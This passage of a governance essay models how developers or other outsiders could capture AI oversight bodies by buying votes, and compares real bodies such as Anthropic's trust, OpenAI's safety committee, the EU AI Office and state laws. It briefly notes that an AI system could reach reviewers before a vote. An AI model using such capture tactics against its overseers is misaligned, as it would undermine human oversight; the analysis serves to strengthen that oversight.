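Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines a rule of the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Dewan explains the rule as a defence against capture. A ruler who controls the court can get every judge to agree, while independent judges will usually disagree a little, so one dissenting vote shows that the court was not under the ruler's control.

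Even a small chance of outside control can make a unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety than a split vote. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an outsider controls all seven reviewers and can make them approve anything. A six-to-one vote to approve then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 1,024, but a unanimous vote multiplies them by only about 22.

These figures depend on the reviewers having independent evidence. If they all read the same test results, honest reviewers will often agree, and a body that rejected every proposal they all supported would reject the ones that most clearly deserve approval. An outsider that knew the rule could also try to leave one dissenter in place, although Dewan argues that this costs more. Dewan adds that the rule does not help against an outsider who works through a standing majority. Under a milder version, the body would review unanimous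 approvals a second time, at least when the reviewers worked separately.

Two other features of the Sanhedrin are easier to copy. The most junior judges voted first, before they could defer to their seniors. The court also used 23 judges for some cases and 71 for graver ones.

### Protection outside the vote

Assigning reviewers at random, late in the process, makes approval more expensive to buy. Suppose an oversight body draws seven reviewers from a pool of 21 for each case, with four votes needed to approve, and each reviewer would sell a vote for 20. If the developer knows the panel, approval costs 80. If it has to act before the draw and wants to be certain of approval, it can leave out at most three people, so it has to make 18 offers. If it pays only those who are drawn and vote yes, it pays six people on average, for a total of 120. If it has to pay all 18 in advance, it spends 360.

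A buyer who has to make 18 offers instead of four also has to trust far more people to keep quiet. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one does rises from 19% to 60%.

All this protection disappears once the developer learns who is on the panel, so the draw should come as late as possible. Even a few days' notice may be enough for an AI system to reach all seven members. But a late draw gives reviewers less time to prepare and honest critics less time to answer the developer.

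Some proposals could make targeted influence cheaper. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the government should authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that opted in would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The private bodies would compete on cost, standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. But a developer that can choose its certifier only needs to sway the cheapest one. If three certifiers would cost 40, 80 and 120 to sway, a developer that chooses pays 40, while one assigned a certifier at random would face an average cost of 80. Random assignment would also weaken the competition that Ball wants.

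**Rotation** forces an outsider to win over new members. An outsider that permanently wins over two members can benefit from ten decisions if they keep their seats, but if the seats change hands after every two decisions, it has to start again four times. Rotation doesn't stop outsiders from trying, because money tends to go to whoever holds the seat, as it did in Congress and on the Security Council. Frequent rotation also leaves a body with less experience and gives members less time to build the trust that helps them resist pivotal offers and threats.

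**A funded opponent.** In the earlier example, a rival willing to spend 60 raised the capture cost from 80 to 240. We shouldn't expect the same effect from a public advocate, whose job is to argue against each application, because it can't bid for votes. But it can make a bad vote more embarrassing, which raises the accountability cost. In Dal Bó's three-member committee, raising that cost from 4 to 30 raises the price under public voting from 12 to 80. The advocate needs access to the evidence and enough time to respond, and that time delays good applications as well as bad ones.

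**Independent evidence.** As the example of the 100 systems showed, a weak evaluator may add cost and delay without adding safety. If the body relies on a single good evaluator, that evaluator becomes a target, because an outsider that sways it may not need to approach any of the members. Using two evaluators that the developer neither chooses nor pays directly would be safer but would cost about twice as much.

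**Contact registers.** Recording every meeting between members and outsiders should make secret deals riskier, but publishing the record before the vote could make votes cheaper to buy. Public offers can cost an outsider less than private ones because, when offers are public, each member expects the others to accept.

*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives the example of the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who walked free from a trial in 1962 after tampering with the jury. Hoffa approached several jurors through middlemen and continued even after one juror reported an offer. Another juror was apparently willing to sell his vote for help with a promotion. Louis-Sidois and Musolff think Hoffa wanted the jurors to believe that he had already bought the others.

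A register could create the same impression by letting D see that the developer has just met C and E. If no organised opponent is watching, members should report contacts to an inspector immediately, and the inspector should publish them after the vote. If there is an opponent, earlier publication is probably better, because it can't respond to meetings it doesn't know about.

**Cooling-off periods.** A job after leaving office is a convenient reward because nobody has to hand over money before the vote. Suppose a job with the developer is worth 100 to a member. If the member must wait two years to take it, and there is an even chance that the developer will no longer need or remember the favour by then, the promise is worth only 50. These odds are invented, but two years is a long time for an AI company to keep an unwritten promise. However, fewer experts will want to serve if they can't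 return to the industry straight away, though paying members during the waiting period would help.

**One rule limits how many reviewers may use the same AI model.** If no more than two of five may do so, an outsider can't win a majority by swaying one model. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, though, so it would be safer still if some reviewers read the original evidence before seeing any summary. This is slow, so a body could reserve it for its most important cases.

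The table compares all these choices using figures from the examples above. The units differ between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Effect on capture cost | When this holds | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six votes of seven instead of four | 1.18 → 2.38 | One outsider, public offers, private opinions | Two refusals block a decision |
| Unanimity instead of four votes of seven | 1.18 → 7 | As above | One refusal blocks a decision; possibly more errors if reviewers don't share results |
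| Ten times as many members, same proportion of votes | 1.18 → 3.84 | One outsider; the cost may fall if outsiders compete | More salaries, slower meetings |
| Voting in turn | 1.18 → 1.75 with 7 members; 3.84 → 2.26 with 70 | One outsider | Members may copy each other |
| Secret voting | 12 → 28, or no change if accountability is strong | The public holds the whole body responsible | Nobody can remove only the bad members |
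| Majority right to switch to unanimity | 0 → 20 | Members hear the offers first and switch by secret vote | Delay, and easier blocking after a switch |
| Pact with a penalty of 20 | 0 → 60 | Members can enforce it | Members may use it to charge more |
| Late random assignment | 80 → 120, or 360 if paid in advance | The outsider must act before the draw | Less time to prepare |
| Rotation | One purchase → five, over ten decisions | Loyalty ends with the seat | Less experience and trust |
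| Funded opponent | 12 → 80 | It raises the accountability cost from 4 to 30, and votes are public | Delay to good proposals too |
| Independent evidence | Harder to win with a biased test | The evaluator catches most unsafe systems | Money, time and a new target |
| Contact register | Raises the risk of exposure | The timing suits whether there is an opponent | Paperwork; early publication can help the outsider |
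| Cooling-off period | Halves the value of a promised job | The promise has an even chance of lasting | Fewer willing experts |
| No more than two reviewers per AI model | One source to sway → two | The models don't share the same weakness | More reading, more disagreement |

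## How do today's AI oversight bodies measure up?

A developer in the United States or the European Union can release a new general-purpose AI model without first getting approval from any of the main oversight bodies. Some of these bodies can halt or punish a release, but if they do nothing, the model stays in use. Swaying them therefore costs developers less than it costs their opponents, because developers only have to block a decision, not obtain one.

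Developers also supply most of the evidence. The table covers the same six questions for each body and for the outside evaluators that inform them.

| Body | Seats | Votes needed | If it does nothing | Who appoints and removes | Who supplies the evidence | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 | 3, if a majority decides | The directors stay and the company carries on | Serving trustees, after consulting the company | Mostly the company | The company provides resources |
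| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 4 when set up | A majority, by legal default | The release goes ahead | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Mostly the company | OpenAI |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | 31, if a majority decides | No alert, but the AI Office can still act | European Commission | Developers, through the AI Office, and members' own research | EU budget |
| EU AI Office | None; part of the Commission | The Commission decides | The model stays on the market | European Commission | Developers, who must answer, and its own tests | EU budget |
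| California (SB 53) | None | One official, the attorney general | The model stays on the market | Voters | Developers and whistleblowers | The state |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | None | One official, the attorney general | The model stays on the market | Voters | Mostly developers | The state |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | None | One auditor's findings | The model stays on the market | The developer, if it hires the auditor | Mostly the developer | The developer, if it hires the auditor |
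| Outside evaluators such as METR | None | Their own judgement | The release goes ahead | Themselves | Mostly the developer | Mostly donors |

The models predict where influence would cost little if someone tried to use it. A low predicted cost is not evidence that a body has been captured, and all of its members may be honest.

### Anthropic: trustees who choose directors

Anthropic's Trust chooses most of the company's directors but doesn't review models itself. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove the directors who will fill most of the board's authorised seats. It has no vote on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, on which the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes. International Business Times' *Anthropic Founders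 To Keep 50.1% Voting Control After IPO* (2026) described the same division of power in mid-November.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust and the founders can together elect every director. An outsider could buy every publicly traded share without gaining a board seat, as long as most of the founders agree. If they don't, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. This is a strong defence against a rich investor, but it doesn't protect the Trust from the company itself, which has the most obvious interest in the Trust's decisions.

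The company's filing describes the Trust as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". Anthropic (2026) adds that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors. Trustees therefore don't get richer when the share price rises, which removes one obvious way to reward them.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust still depend on the company in other ways. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees choose their own successors but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

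The Trust's power over individual decisions is limited. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, says the Trust can block important decisions. But the company's filing, as Popular AI summarises it, gives the trustees no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. Both accounts can be true if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that Anthropic's charter before the share sale required advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice helps only if the trustees have time to persuade or replace directors before the company acts.

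### Empty seats and a way round the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic announced that the Trust would have five seats with one-year terms. If a majority is enough, an outsider who sways three trustees can choose four of the company's seven directors, who may then serve for years. At 20 per person, that costs 60, compared with 80 for swaying four directors separately. The three trustees could also replace the other two when their terms end. But short terms also let honest trustees remove a compromised colleague just as quickly.

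Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October that a new appointment had filled one of the trust's two vacancies. Only three trustees had served since August. During those weeks, two votes were enough if a majority of serving trustees could decide, but any one trustee could block a decision if it needed three votes regardless of vacancies.

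One vacancy arose when a trustee left to become a senior executive at Anthropic. We have no reason to think the prospect of a job affected the trustee's earlier decisions, but a cooling-off period between the two roles would be a sensible precaution.

An empty seat on the board matters even more. In early October, according to loops, the Trust had filled three of its four seats on the board, and the other three directors came from shareholders. The vacancy turned the Trust's 4–3 majority into a 3–3 split, which management could win because the chief executive, one of the three shareholder directors, could break a tie. The charter guaranteed the Trust a majority of the authorised seats, but not of the directors serving at any given time. The trustees can fix this by filling the seat, but an outsider that benefits from the vacancy only has to delay their choice.

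The Trust's opponents may also be able to bypass it. The original rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority was due to rise over time. Morley and colleagues call this power a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust under the new structure.

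Because the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, its capture cost can be no higher than the cost of persuading them to do so. If swaying three trustees costs 60 but the founders and employees would overrule them for 30, an outsider pays 30. The founders still run the company, so if management wants to overrule the Trust, the employees may be the only obstacle. But the same rule also protects against an outsider that has captured the trustees, because the founders and employees could undo the damage.

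Anthropic's employees vote through a special class of stock. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose this stock if they go to work for a competitor. A competitor therefore can't collect votes by hiring them.

Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a director who votes to delay a model may put funding at risk as well as sales. These terms resemble an outcome-contingent offer in which the reward depends on growth, though nothing suggests that Google designed them to influence safety decisions.

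According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board's safety and risk committee has two members. Unless either can act alone, one member can block the committee by refusing to act. Because the Trust, which is made up of outsiders, controls the board, Anthropic is also exempt from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. This exemption has allowed the company to put its president on the nominating committee.

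Under the design, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has disappeared. An outsider that won control of the elections would then need at least two annual rounds to replace a majority of directors.

Publishing the rules makes all of this easier to check. Bilanz reported on 22 October that the Trust's terms were secret, and four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its share documents. In 2023 Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it wasn't yet ready to recommend to others. The vacancies support that caution, because a rule written for five trustees may work differently with three.

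### OpenAI: a committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over a release than Anthropic's Trust. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written commitments in return for not opposing the change. Under these commitments, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

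OpenAI describes the committee as an independent board oversight committee. The commitments support that description most clearly for the chair, because the chair can't sit on the company's board. They also gave the Foundation until October 2026 to have at least two directors, including the chair, who don't sit on that board. Other committee members could still serve on both boards, and those who have approved the company's plans as directors may find it harder to halt them as committee members.

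The committee had four members when OpenAI gave it this independent role in 2024. Under Delaware law, a committee can act by a majority of those present if most of its members attend, unless its own rules differ. If all four members would vote to halt a release, a developer could stop them by persuading two to vote against the halt, since a 2–2 vote would fail, or to stay away, since the other two couldn't hold a valid meeting. Either plan would cost 40 at 20 per person, but an absence is easier to explain than a vote. Requiring the committee's approval for a release would remove this weakness, though it would also let absent members hold up a safe model.

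On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. This rule makes a bad decision harder to defend, which raises the accountability cost. The OpenAI Foundation still has a financial interest, because it owned about a quarter of the company after the reorganisation and halting a release could reduce the money it has for charity. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable stake.

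Two attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its commitments. Either can act without the other, so OpenAI would have to sway both to be sure of avoiding a lawsuit. But the commitments they enforce are about how OpenAI makes decisions, and the committee still has to judge each model.

### The EU: many experts and one office

The European Union separates raising an alarm from responding to it. The AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts, with up to 60 members under the European Commission's rules. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office may then investigate.

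A large panel makes it expensive to suppress an alert. If an alert needs 31 of 60 votes and every member supports it, an outsider has to sway 30 of them. At 20 each, that costs 600. But the outsider can let the alert go through and try to sway the Office instead, because the law allows the Commission to use its powers after an alert but doesn't require it to. If one senior official would shelve the matter for 20, most of the protection that the panel's size provides is lost. The alert would still put the warning on record, which makes inaction harder to justify later.

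The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. The AI Office does not claim to be similarly separate from the Commission, though EU treaties require the Commission itself to act independently. The Commission appoints the panel and runs the Office, so an outsider with influence over the Commission's leadership could affect both.

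The Office's main strength is its access to evidence. It can require a developer to hand over documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The panel can ask the Commission to obtain information for it, but it still depends on the Office's cooperation because it can't demand documents directly. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine is $1.8 billion. A developer facing a fine that large has a reason to spend heavily on influencing the Office, so the Office needs stronger protection than a body that can do developers little harm.

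### Three states and very small fines

California, New York and Illinois don't use voting panels for their frontier AI laws, so pivotal offers would have little effect there. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

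Both states rely on an elected attorney general, who does not claim to be independent of politics, to take developers to court. When offers are simple, one official is often cheaper to sway than a committee. Attorneys general also choose which cases to bring, so a developer may need only a long delay from them rather than a favourable decision.

However, each state can act alone. Suppose a developer breaks both laws, and each attorney general would accept 20 to ignore the breach. The developer would have to pay 40 to avoid both cases. If both attorneys general had to agree before either could sue, either could veto a case, so the developer would have to pay only one of them, for a total of 20.

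The fines may be too small to make influencing an oversight body worthwhile. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York has the same cap for a first violation. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A developer that worried only about the fine could pay it. In practice it would also worry about publicity and repeat violations, but the low fine still limits how much it would spend to avoid a case.

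Developers also write the frameworks they have to follow. This gives them some of the power of the chair in the agenda-setting model, who chooses how strict a rule to propose. A developer that promises little is less likely to violate its own framework. The laws limit this power by listing subjects a framework must cover, and publication lets critics compare companies' promises.

California's whistleblower protections give the state a source of evidence that the developer doesn't control. One employee can reveal an incident that the company didn't report. To hide a problem, an outsider would have to silence every employee who knows about it, which is harder than swaying one official.

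Illinois will add yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. How independent the auditors are in practice will depend on who chooses and pays them. If developers hire their own auditors, as companies usually do, they can look for the one that is cheapest to sway, as with the competing certifiers. A state could prevent this by assigning auditors at random, without creating a new veto point.

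### Evaluators who need permission to look

Many of these bodies may read the same safety report from a developer. That report could then mislead them all at once, even though each body decides separately, just as one AI summary could mislead all the reviewers who share it.

Outside evaluators could provide a second source, but they often depend on the developer for access. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could accelerate other developers.

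The reason for the redactions is serious, because details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors and could make the safety problem worse. METR also saw the evidence before reaching its conclusion. But readers have to take more of that conclusion on trust, and the company that decides what to redact has an interest in how the report looks. An oversight body could reduce this problem by reading the full evidence in confidence and stating whether it supports the published findings.

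METR describes itself as independent and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one possible reward, but the evaluator still needs developers to give it access in the future.

Suppose an evaluator hopes to study five more models from a company and values access to each at 10. If it thinks a harsh report carries a one-in-five chance of losing all that access, publishing the report has an expected loss of 10. The evaluator faces this pressure even if the developer never makes or intends a threat. METR's open criticism of the redactions is some evidence that this pressure hasn't silenced it, but we can't observe what a more cautious evaluator would have left out.

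A legal right to examine models would weaken this pressure. Illinois's audit requirement should help because a developer that dislikes one audit can't refuse the next, though it might be able to change auditors. The AI Office has stronger powers, since it can demand access and choose who does the testing. A company could still provide misleading documents or dispute what the Office needs, but it couldn't end the review simply by withdrawing permission.
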